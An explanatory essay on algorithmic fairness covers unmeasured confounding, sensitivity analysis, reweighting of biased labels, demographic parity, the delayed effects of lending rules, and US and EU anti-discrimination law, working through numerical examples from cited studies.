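A modeller can also draw the wrong diagram. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects what car a person buys. If the modeller reverses the last arrow, the car appears to be a cause of salary that race does not affect. A supposedly fair predictor of salary will then use the car and bring the effect of race back in. If one racial group is small, the modeller may also miss the effect of race on education and treat education as safe to use. Ma and colleagues propose a method that learns from data to generate counterfactual records without being given a diagram. It still depends on general causal assumptions, and they accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model.

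*CAFP* (2026) avoids using the diagram by averaging a model's predictions for a person's actual group and for the other group, without recalculating the covariates. This removes the direct use of group membership, but it would not change the prediction for the woman with $7,000 in savings. The lender looks only at savings, so its two predictions about her are identical.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that recalculates the covariates before averaging. It would average the woman's prediction with $7,000 in group 1 and her prediction with $11,000 in group 0, weighting each by the probability of that group. She would get the same result whichever group she belonged to, but the lender needs a causal model to calculate the $11,000.

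Auditors who are unsure of the diagram can at least calculate a fairness measure under each plausible diagram and see whether their conclusion changes. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes one such measure, the "positive switch rate", which is the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one in another group. The perfect predictor refuses 600 people in group 1, of whom 200 would have been approved if they had been in group 0, so its positive switch rate for group 1 is 33%.

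Full causal diagrams are rarely available, according to *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026). *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that insurance researchers have given little attention to counterfactual fairness, partly because causal models are hard to specify and partly because regulators would need to turn counterfactual outcomes into enforceable rules.

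## What causes that nobody measured do to a fairness test

A causal diagram can be right about all the recorded variables and still leave out something that affects them. The missing cause can hide discrimination or make fair treatment look discriminatory.

### Discrimination hidden by an unrecorded skill

Suppose 200 applicants from each group get the same score on an employer's test, and the employer hires 100 from each group. Covariate-based equal opportunity requires the same decision for people with the same covariates. An auditor who checks this criterion finds that the employer hired 50% of each group and sees nothing wrong.

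The employer also interviews everyone and learns how skilled they are, but keeps no record of it. Half the applicants in group 0 are highly skilled, compared with three quarters in group 1. (This could happen if people in group 1 had less chance to prepare for the test and so needed more skill to reach the same score.)

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled applicants hired | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
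| Other applicants hired | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All applicants hired | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Highly skilled people in group 1 are 20 points less likely to get the job than equally skilled people in group 0. The auditor can't see this because group 1 has more highly skilled people, which brings its overall hiring rate back up to 50%.

Statisticians call skill an omitted variable here. Its effect on the comparison follows a simple formula:

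gap in hiring rates = average discrimination + (difference in how common the skill is × difference the skill makes to hiring)

Discrimination lowers the chance of being hired by 20 percentage points for three quarters of group 1 and doesn't affect the rest, so it lowers the group's average by 15 points. Skill is 25 points more common in group 1 and raises the chance of being hired by 60 points in group 0, so the difference in skill adds 15 points, bringing the total to zero.

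This employer would fail equal opportunity in the original sense if the recorded outcome were skill, since the true positive rates are 80% for group 0 and 60% for group 1. But an employer usually finds out how skilled people are only by hiring them. Its records would show that 80 of the 100 people it hired from group 0 were highly skilled, and 90 of the 100 from group 1, but not that it had turned away 20 highly skilled people from group 0 and 60 from group 1.

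An unrecorded factor can also cause a false alarm. Suppose that, among applicants with the same test score, half of group 0 but only a quarter of group 1 are highly skilled. If the employer hires 80% of highly skilled applicants and 20% of the rest in both groups, it hires 50% of group 0 and 35% of group 1. An auditor who has no record of skill would find a gap of 15 percentage points, although the employer treats equally skilled applicants alike.

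### The Berkeley admissions data

The same difficulty affects the Berkeley graduate admissions case, where women's choice of more competitive departments seemed to explain their lower admission rate. Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed the 1973 data and concluded that there was no pattern of discrimination in admissions. The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within each department can mislead if an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

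Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues took up this objection in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). Assuming that no hidden cause affects sex, they found that hidden causes of department choice and admission could explain the data for the six largest departments without any direct effect of sex on decisions. They therefore call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable" from these data.

Their method can seldom reach any other verdict when applicants are spread over several departments. For each department, it puts these limits on how much being a woman changes the chance of admission:

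- lower limit = share of all women who apply there and get in + share of all men who apply there and don't − 1
- upper limit = 1 − share of all women who apply there and don't get in − share of all men who apply there and do

Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women apply to a department that admits all the men and rejects all the women. The method's limits on the effect of sex are −100 and +40 percentage points. This range includes zero, so the method can't rule out that sex made no difference, because the men who chose that department might all have been strong applicants and the women all weak ones.

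### Why causal criteria do not escape the problem

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person get the same prediction they would have got in another group. Testing for it means working out what else about the person would have been different, and a cause that nobody measured can make that calculation wrong.

In the earlier savings example, the lender assumed that belonging to group 1 cost people $4,000, so it required savings of $9,000 from group 0 and $5,000 from group 1. Suppose the groups are religions, and people from a poor region are more likely both to belong to group 1 and to have low savings. If region accounts for $1,000 of the gap, group membership costs only $3,000. A woman in group 1 with $5,500 gets a loan, but in group 0 she would have had $8,500 and the lender would have refused her. The rule is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it passes the test under the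 lender's model.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, write that such tests assume that, among people with the same earlier covariates, group membership is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. They note that nobody can verify this from observational data, so analysts usually include as many covariates as they can.

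But adding covariates can also hide discrimination that has already affected them, such as unfairly low interview scores for women. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that an analyst who studies only the final hiring choice, and treats interview scores as given, makes the assumption more plausible but can no longer detect earlier discrimination.

### Assuming a limit on the hidden cause

Sensitivity analysis lets analysts draw conclusions despite a hidden cause. It goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether smoking causes lung cancer. The analyst assumes a strength for the hidden cause, recalculates the result, and increases the strength until the conclusion changes. Experts then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible.

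Suppose an auditor finds that an employer hires 50% of group 0 and 35% of group 1 at the same test score. By the formula for the omitted skill, a hidden skill that raises the chance of being hired by 60 percentage points could explain the whole gap if it were 25 percentage points more common in group 0. One that raises it by 30 points would have to be 50 points more common.

If the auditor is confident that no relevant skill is more than 10 percentage points more common in group 0, hidden skill can explain at most 10 of the 15 points, because no skill can raise anyone's chance by more than 100 points. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) makes the general point that the possible error stays finite even if the hidden cause explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. But the analyst always has to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cause is related to the treatment, which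 here is group membership.

### Law students and hospital staff

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to the law-school data. Like Fair Add, their model predicts first-year grades from the parts of each student's undergraduate grades and LSAT score that it leaves unexplained, but it also allows undergraduate grades to affect LSAT scores. The model assumes that the two unexplained parts are unrelated. If something unmeasured, such as family wealth, raises both, that assumption is false and the predictor may not be fair.

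To measure how much unmeasured causes affect the fairness test, they assume a correlation between the unexplained parts and fit the model again. They use the new model to work out what each student's record would have been if the student were of another race. They then run the original predictor on the real and altered records and average the squared difference between the predictions.

This measure of unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small fault in the model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final climb. If so, only the gradual rise reflects the hidden cause.

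They also used a 2014 survey to predict the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organization. Three covariates give three correlations, which can't always all reach the limit at once. For example, if two of the unexplained parts are uncorrelated with each other, the third can't have a correlation above 0.71 with both. So a computer has to search for the worst combination. The results followed a similar pattern.

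In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that ignored it. But the researchers measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, which weakens this comparison. They compared those predictors' outputs with the fair predictor's on the same real records, and didn't test how the ordinary predictors' outputs would change with race.

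### Bounds on each causal route

The 2019 method considers only hidden causes that covariates share, so it would miss the region in the savings example, which affects group membership. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) also allows for hidden causes that affect group membership, and calculates upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity.

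The width of the bounds depends on a number, Γ, that the analyst chooses. In the simplest version, Γ = 2 means that learning the hidden fact about someone could at most double or halve the odds that they belong to group 1. The hidden-skill example is just within this limit. The groups are equally large at the given test score, so the odds are 1 to 1 before skill is known. They are 150 to 100 among highly skilled people and 50 to 100 among the rest, which is half the original odds.

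Schröder and colleagues also train predictors to keep the worst case within these bounds close to zero. The table shows results for simulated data with a hidden cause. The bounds are in percentage points. The last column gives the probability that a model ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Predictor | Direct part | Indirect part | Ranking accuracy |
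|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 | 0.82 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 | 0.79 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | 0.76 |

Here the extra protection reduces accuracy only slightly. At the next level of hidden influence, however, the worst-case predictor's ranking accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.80 for the one built on the assumption that nothing was hidden. A predictor that barely distinguishes between people will look fair under almost any assumption, so these bounds mean little without the accuracy figures.

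The researchers then used a US survey of prisoners to predict sentences for drug offences. They treated citizenship and the imprisonment of family members as hidden causes. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white than for white offenders, while a model trained with Γ = 2 predicted similar sentences for both. Since nobody knows the true effects of race in these data, the researchers can't establish that Γ = 2 was enough.

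### When past decisions used unrecorded information

Unmeasured causes also affect tests of equal opportunity in its original sense when outcomes are missing for people an earlier decision maker rejected. In lending, reweighting the available records corrects for this only if approved and rejected applicants with the same covariates would have repaid equally often. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) assume only a limit on how far the two groups' repayment rates can differ, then calculate the highest and lowest error rates that limit allows.

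In the earlier example of the loan officer who interviewed low scorers in group 1, reweighting gave a true positive rate of 38%. This estimate assumed that the 495 rejected applicants would have repaid as often as the 165 the officer approved after an interview, 60 of whom repaid. If the rejected applicants would have repaid only a third as often, 60 of them would have repaid, and the true positive rate is 200 out of 400, or 50%. A lender who accepts these two repayment rates as limits can conclude that the true positive rate is between 38% and 50%.

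Here the lender doesn't need a limit to know that the cut-off violates equal opportunity. Even if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the rate would be 200 out of 340, or 59%, which is below the 70% in group 0.

Real cases are rarely so clear. Rambachan and colleagues studied 372,346 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third led to a loan, partly because some applicants declined the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere. The researchers built a simple score to predict default within five months. Its mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others. This difference could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as borrowers with the same covariates.

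That figure concerns the size of the score's errors, which equal opportunity doesn't restrict. The income groups hardly differed in ranking accuracy, which summarizes true and false positive rates over all cut-offs, at 0.62 and 0.60. Under the mild assumption that applicants without a loan could be up to 1.25 times as likely to default, these figures become ranges of 0.58 to 0.65 for the lower-income group and 0.57 to 0.65 for the other, so the score could rank either group better.

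The assumption also affects who gets credit. The researchers built another score on the assumption that applicants without a loan may be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to that score would change the decision for 10% of all applicants.

### Bounds without an assumed limit

Some researchers try to do without a limit. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) sample many causal models that fit both the data and a given diagram, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. They tested this on COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high.

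High COMPAS scores were 25 percentage points more common among Black defendants than among others. Rho and colleagues estimated that between 23 and 28 points of this gap were spurious, meaning that they came from causes associated with race and not from race itself. The range is narrow because their causal diagram, which an algorithm drew from the data, contains no causal route from race to the score. The spurious part must therefore equal the whole gap, which anyone can calculate from the records. Under the same diagram, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

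The method gave less definite results where the diagram made fewer assumptions. The range for the spurious effect of age was 42 points wide, too wide for any conclusion. The indirect effect of sex could have been anywhere from −6 to +17 points.

### Where the limit comes from

Most audits of this kind need a limit on how strong hidden causes can be, and the data can't supply it. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone can't refute even the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias. An audit can instead report how strong a hidden cause must be to overturn the verdict, which avoids choosing a limit in advance, but somebody still has to decide whether a cause that strong is likely.

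*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) builds this kind of reporting into an audit. In one example, a system fails if its measured unfairness exceeds 0.05. The auditors assumed increasingly strong hidden causes, up to a strength of 1.5 on their scale, and the lower end of the confidence interval was still about 0.21. The finding against the system is therefore robust to hidden causes up to that strength, a limit the auditors chose.

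Rambachan and colleagues show how to derive limits from outside evidence, such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans, or the random assignment of cases to decision makers. Each source requires its own assumption. The first, for example, works only if defaults on other loans are as informative about rejected applicants as about approved ones.

A common alternative is to compare the hidden cause with the recorded ones. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a method by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett that does this formally. An analyst might argue, for instance, that no hidden cause is likely to matter more than education. This is reasonable if the records contain the main reasons for a decision, but in the hiring example the employer relied heavily on skill and never recorded it. An auditor who assumed that the hidden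 cause was no stronger than the recorded ones could badly underestimate how much discrimination equal hiring rates of 50% can conceal.

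## Changing the target, the data or the goal

Counterfactual tests require a model of how each person's life would have gone in another group, and unmeasured causes can make that model wrong. A decision maker can avoid needing such a model by repairing the labels, equalizing approval rates directly, measuring the conditions people live in, or judging a rule by what happens to people afterwards. A hospital can sometimes predict illness instead of medical bills, and a lender can reweight its records to represent applicants it turned away. Often, though, nobody has recorded a better target, and the only labels come from the people whose bias is in question.

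### Reweighting biased labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to undo label bias by changing how much each record counts in training. They assume that fair labels exist and that whoever produced the recorded labels was biased but otherwise wanted to be accurate. Formally, they assume the recorded labels are as close to the fair ones as their amount of bias allows, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

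If fairness means demographic parity, then bias multiplies the odds of a good label by the same factor for everyone in a group. In the earlier example, each of the two groups has 600 safe applicants, of whom 80% repay, and 300 risky ones, of whom 20% do. In group 1, a biased debt collector divides the odds of a recorded repayment by six. The safe applicants' odds fall from 4 to 2/3, so 240 have a repayment on record. The risky applicants' odds fall from 1/4 to 1/24, so 12 do. The lender can recover the original repayment rates by counting each recorded repayer in group 1 six times. The safe applicants then have 1,440 weighted repayments and 360 defaults, a repayment rate of 80%, and the risky ones have 72 and 288, a rate of 20%.

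The lender doesn't know the factor is six, so an algorithm has to find it. The algorithm trains a predictor and checks whether it predicts good outcomes less often for group 1. If so, it gives that group's good labels more weight and trains again. For equal opportunity, the check depends on the unknown fair labels, so Jiang and Nachum use an approximation. They never alter a label, which they think is legally safer than training on records that someone could call falsified.

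The method is less exact if the collector's errors follow a different pattern. Suppose the collector mislabels half of group 1's repayers at random, leaving 240 safe and 30 risky applicants recorded as repaying. The weight that gives both groups the same predicted repayment rate is then about 4.25, and the lender estimates that 74% of safe applicants and 32% of risky ones will repay. A lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay still makes the right decisions. This agrees with Blum and Stangl, who found that a form of reweighting works for random mislabelling. A lender that needs a 75% chance of repayment, however, would wrongly refuse the safe applicants.

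A more serious problem arises if the groups really do repay at different rates. With demographic parity as the standard, the algorithm would treat the whole difference as label bias, so it would overestimate repayment in a group whose lower rate came from past exclusion. The lender would then make loans that borrowers couldn't repay.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets. On the Adult census data, it reduced the violation of equal opportunity from 0.120 to 0.009, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 14.5%. On COMPAS, adjusting a finished predictor worked better than reweighting, with a violation of 0.026 rather than 0.077 and an error rate of 31.6% rather than 33.6%. They could test only against the recorded labels, so neither result shows that the method recovered fair labels.

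The researchers also tested reweighting on handwritten digits, for which they had the correct labels. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2. An uncorrected model was 88.2% accurate on correctly labelled test images, and the reweighted model was 96.2% accurate, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. However, the researchers had specified that 2s should make up 10% of the algorithm's predictions. A lender would need the equivalent figure for repayment, which biased records don't contain.

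### Inferring the decision people deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, make more specific assumptions about how bias works. They try to infer from records of past decisions, such as which applicants an employer interviewed, which of those decisions the applicants deserved. In philosophy, "desert" means what a person deserves for their actions, efforts or abilities.

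They assume that people with the same covariates deserve the same decision whatever their group, and that bias runs in only one direction. The employer may turn away deserving people in the disadvantaged group and interview undeserving people in the other, but never the reverse. Finally, they need a covariate that helps determine what people deserve but doesn't affect how likely the employer is to treat them unfairly.

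Suppose that covariate is the quality of a person's résumé, which is either high or low.

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve an interview | 50% | 20% |
| Interviewed, group 0 | 55% | 28% |
| Interviewed, group 1 | 30% | 12% |

An analyst sees only the last two rows. In group 1, the employer turns away the same share of deserving applicants at both levels of quality, so the ratio of interview rates, 30 to 12, must equal the ratio of deserved rates. In group 0, the employer favours the same share of undeserving applicants at both levels, so the ratio of refusal rates, 45 to 72, must equal the ratio of undeserving shares. Only deserved rates of 50% and 20% satisfy both conditions. The analyst can then infer that the employer turned away 40% of deserving applicants in group 1 and interviewed 10% of undeserving ones in group 0.

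Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 4,870 fictitious résumés from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. Employers had called back 9.7% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. They estimated that 1.6% of decisions differed from the one the applicant deserved (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.4%), which is substantial when only 8% of applicants got a callback. Almost all of this unfairness was discrimination against applicants with Black-sounding names rather than favouritism towards the others. The estimates were highest for a cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, nearly all seeking jobs as sales representatives. In that cluster, a deserving applicant with a Black-sounding name had about a 60% chance of being passed over.

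The choice of target strongly affected who would get a callback. An ordinary model trained on employers' actual decisions would reject 65% of the applicants with Black-sounding names whom the new rule would call back, compared with 51% for a model trained with Jiang and Nachum's weights.

Nobody can check these results against the decisions people deserved. The experiment suits the method unusually well because the researchers wrote the résumés and assigned their quality, but an employer might be less willing to pass over an outstanding Black applicant than an average one, which would violate the assumption about quality. The method also assumes that the decision maker never approves undeserving people in the disadvantaged group or refuses deserving people in the other. In simulations where the decision maker approved 10% of the former and refused 10% of the latter, the 95% confidence interval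 contained the true amount of unfairness only about 85% of the time.

The method also leaves inherited disadvantage in place. If past exclusion left an applicant with less work experience, the model treats that applicant as less deserving. Zhang and colleagues let a decision maker choose how much support to add for the disadvantaged group, but the data can't determine that amount.

### Demographic parity as a remedy

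Demographic parity ignores recorded outcomes, so it is a sensible remedy for biased records when there is good reason to think the groups are equally qualified. But a lender still has to choose whom to approve within each group, and it normally uses the biased records to do so.

In the earlier debt collector example, each group has 600 repayers, but the collector has wrongly recorded 200 of group 1's as defaulters. The lender approves 520 people in group 0 and 380 in group 1, including only 20 of the 200 mislabelled repayers. To satisfy demographic parity, it has to approve 140 more people in group 1. If all of them are mislabelled repayers, the real true positive rate in group 1 rises from 57% to 80%, the same as in group 0. But a score trained on the collector's records probably ranks the mislabelled people near the bottom, so the lender may instead approve the 80 other repayers it had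 refused and 60 people who will default. The true positive rate then rises only to 70%, and 19% of group 1's approved borrowers default, compared with 8% of group 0's.

Demographic parity can also hide discrimination that depends on something nobody recorded, as it did for the employer that hired half of each group. Whether it helps with inherited disadvantage depends largely on whether the decision helps repair the damage. A college place with tutoring can do that, but a loan that ends in default can't.

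### Measuring social circumstances

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should measure the conditions that cause disadvantage rather than look only at race and sex. They define a social determinant as a feature of a place or institution, not of a person. Social forces such as public investment must largely explain why the feature varies, and the boundaries of the area must not depend on the characteristics being measured. School funding per pupil in a postal area qualifies, but the postal code itself doesn't because, as they point out, nobody can improve a postal code, whereas a government can improve the schools in it.

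As evidence, Tang and colleagues point out that people of the same race and sex live in very different circumstances. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one US hospital system, white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening nearly five years later, at the median, than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both groups. In a simulation, giving women in poor areas the screening pattern of women in rich areas raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. Tang and colleagues don't claim that the simulation measures the effect of any real barrier.

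Tang and colleagues also model a selective college that reserves places for an underrepresented minority. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, and the minority is more concentrated in the poor one. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared, but within each region preparation doesn't depend on race. The model therefore leaves out discrimination inside schools, which they acknowledge is important.

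They prove that a quota can set a higher bar for majority applicants from the poor region than for minority applicants from the rich one. Suppose a college has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from the minority. If it reserves 30 places for the minority, it admits 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of the rest, a ratio of 1.7. By their theorem, the college avoids the higher bar only if there is some score that applicants from the rich region are at least 1.7 times as likely to reach as applicants from the poor one. If it reserves 40 places, they must be at least 2.7 times as likely to reach it.

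The quota becomes more likely to disadvantage majority applicants from the poor region as the regions become more equal. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, but it is less worrying than it sounds because applicants from the poor region have less disadvantage to make up for when the regions are nearly equal. The model still shows that a rule based only on race can fail to help people who grew up in the same bad conditions as those it helps.

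Of the four kinds of hidden bias, this approach mainly addresses inherited disadvantage. It can also turn an unmeasured cause, such as the quality of local schools, into a measured one. It requires data on where people live, which the Adult dataset, for example, doesn't include. Tang and colleagues suggest attaching an index of neighbourhood deprivation to each record, so that researchers don't have to handle exact addresses. Public health researchers already use such indices to measure socio-economic status, but have found that no single index suits every purpose. An auditor can apply equal opportunity to places as well as to races, as in the Philadelphia study of credit scores, which equalized true positive rates between lower-income and other neighbourhoods.

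A neighbourhood average still gives little information about one family's circumstances, and a lender could misuse the same data. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and deliberately ignores their incomes and credit histories. The bank's scores can be calibrated by race even though it denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants in risky areas.

### Whether borrowers end up better off

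Another way to judge a lending rule is by its effect on borrowers. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analysed how fairness criteria change a group's average credit score. Hardt, who had helped to propose equal opportunity two years earlier, co-wrote it. In the paper's model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. Applicants the lender refuses keep the same score on average.

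Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A lender that earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default needs that chance to be above 80% to expect a profit. Loans to people between these two levels help the borrowers on average but lose money for the lender. Loans to people whose chance of repayment is below two thirds hurt both on average.

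Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance, 200 have a 30% chance, and the other 400 have a 5% chance.

| Lowest chance of repayment the lender accepts | True positive rate | Average change in group 1's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | +10.5 points |
| 70% | 80% | +12.0 points |
| 30% | 95% | −4.5 points |

A lender that cares only about profit stops at 90%. If equal opportunity makes it raise the true positive rate to 80%, group 1 gains. If the criterion requires 95%, group 1 is worse off than if the lender had made no loans. This can happen when group 0 is much larger and the score identifies its repayers very well, because the lender then loses less by approving too many people in group 1 than by refusing good borrowers in group 0.

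Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when a profit-seeking lender approves a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its repayers. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower approval rate, but it can lead to even more bad loans. Liu and colleagues found that either criterion can help the disadvantaged group in cases where the other harms it. A regulator therefore needs to know how scores are distributed in each group to choose between them.

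The results are more favourable to both criteria when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. The lender then starts out making too few loans to that group, so it can increase lending further before borrowers start to suffer. This is a good argument for using a fairness criterion where there is evidence of measurement bias.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the lender pursue the goal directly, by choosing the cut-off that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that cut-off is 70% if the lost profit stays within the limit. The rule doesn't refer to group 0, but it requires a reliable estimate of how loans change people's lives. The model covers only one round of lending, and a credit score is a narrow measure of how someone is doing.

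A fairer lending rule may eventually reduce the lender's losses. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study lending in which the same applicants return. An applicant on whom the lender expects only to break even may repay, return with a higher score and become profitable. If the applicant defaults instead, the lender can refuse the next application. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could have had lower losses later by using a fairer rule, without making the outcome less fair.

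This holds most easily for a rule that reduces the worst-off group's losses and never lowers any group's approval rate. A rule that equalizes losses between groups, as a version of equal opportunity does, may also lead the lender to refuse some good applicants in the advantaged group. For the same to hold then, the lender must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing those applicants.

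Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that judges its predictor only by accuracy may appear to improve because its loans have harmed people. Borrowers who default lose credit score points, which makes them easier to classify.

### Choosing a policy by its consequences

In 2023 Corbett-Davies and Goel published an expanded version of their critique with three co-authors. They argue that a decision maker should estimate risk as accurately as possible and then openly weigh the benefits and drawbacks of different policies, without requiring any fixed fairness criterion.

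One of their examples uses data modelled on the records behind Obermeyer's health-care study. A programme for patients with complex needs has about 1,000 places for nearly 50,000 patients, and a hospital wants to enrol those likely to have high medical costs. If it enrols the patients with the highest predicted risk, 758 of them turn out to have high costs, and 205 are Black. If it must enrol the same share of high-cost patients from each racial group, as equal opportunity requires, the figures fall to 747 and 113.

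Black patients lose places because more of them have high costs. The unconstrained rule selects a larger share of high-cost Black patients than of high-cost white patients, so equalizing those shares means raising the threshold for Black patients. Demographic parity leads to the same result here.

Among women aged 25 to 34, equal opportunity increases the number of Black patients enrolled, so one might argue that the hospital should use the criterion only when it helps the disadvantaged group. Many other policies also increase that number, and Corbett-Davies and Goel see no reason to prefer the one that happens to equalize error rates. This is a fair objection to using equal opportunity to choose a policy, but a weaker one to using it to find problems, since an unexplained gap in error rates can still be a reason to investigate.

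They also ask what the hospital should predict. Even if it predicts health instead of costs, the programme may not help the sickest patients most. In a simple analysis, the estimated benefit of enrolment was almost unrelated to how many chronic conditions a patient had (correlation 0.05). A hospital that wants to improve health as much as possible would enrol the patients who would benefit most, but it would need good evidence about the programme's effects to identify them.

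*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn such goals into a rule. Its example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that can pay for some clients' rides to court. A client who misses a court date may go to jail. If the office spends its money where each dollar prevents the most missed dates, it favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away, so with a budget of $80,000, the office would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

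The office might accept a few more missed court dates in return for more equal spending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ask it to say how many, by choosing a penalty λ for each group:

value of a policy = average value of its results − sum over groups of λ × |spending per person in the group − spending per person overall|

A computer then finds the policy with the highest value within the budget. The office can also give more weight to clients who often encounter the police, since a missed court date is more likely to lead to jail for them. The figures come from a simplified simulation in which every ride costs $5 a mile and everyone who gets a ride appears in court. A real office would need to experiment to learn which clients rides help.

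This approach is the most direct answer to inherited disadvantage, because the office can decide how much it wants to reduce a gap regardless of what caused it. It doesn't fix bad data, such as arrest records that misrepresent crime. It also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses λ, and an outsider who disagrees with that choice can't show that the resulting policy is mistaken.

### What the law allows

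Equalizing true positive rates usually requires a different cut-off for each group. In the United States, this is risky or illegal when the groups are races. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that group-specific cut-offs may face legal challenges.

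Some race-conscious admissions programmes were legal in 2018, as Corbett-Davies and Goel noted that year. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race. Corbett-Davies and Goel note in their expanded paper that colleges may still consider what applicants say about how race has affected their lives.

US law has also recognized disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 case about the Duke Power Company, which required a high-school diploma for promotion. This requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. Unequal true positive rates could help support a disparate impact claim, but no general rule legally requires equal rates. A 2019 bill in Idaho would have required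 equal error rates for scores used in pretrial decisions, but it never passed.

The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove it from the lending rules. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. Corbett-Davies and Goel also point out that some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws.

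In Europe, the law has often barred companies from holding the data they need for an audit. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as data on race, religion or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most tools for credit scoring and hiring. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

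Being allowed to look for bias does not make it legal to set a lower cut-off for one group. EU equality law allows some positive action, but in 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically gave preference to women over equally qualified men for jobs in which women were underrepresented.
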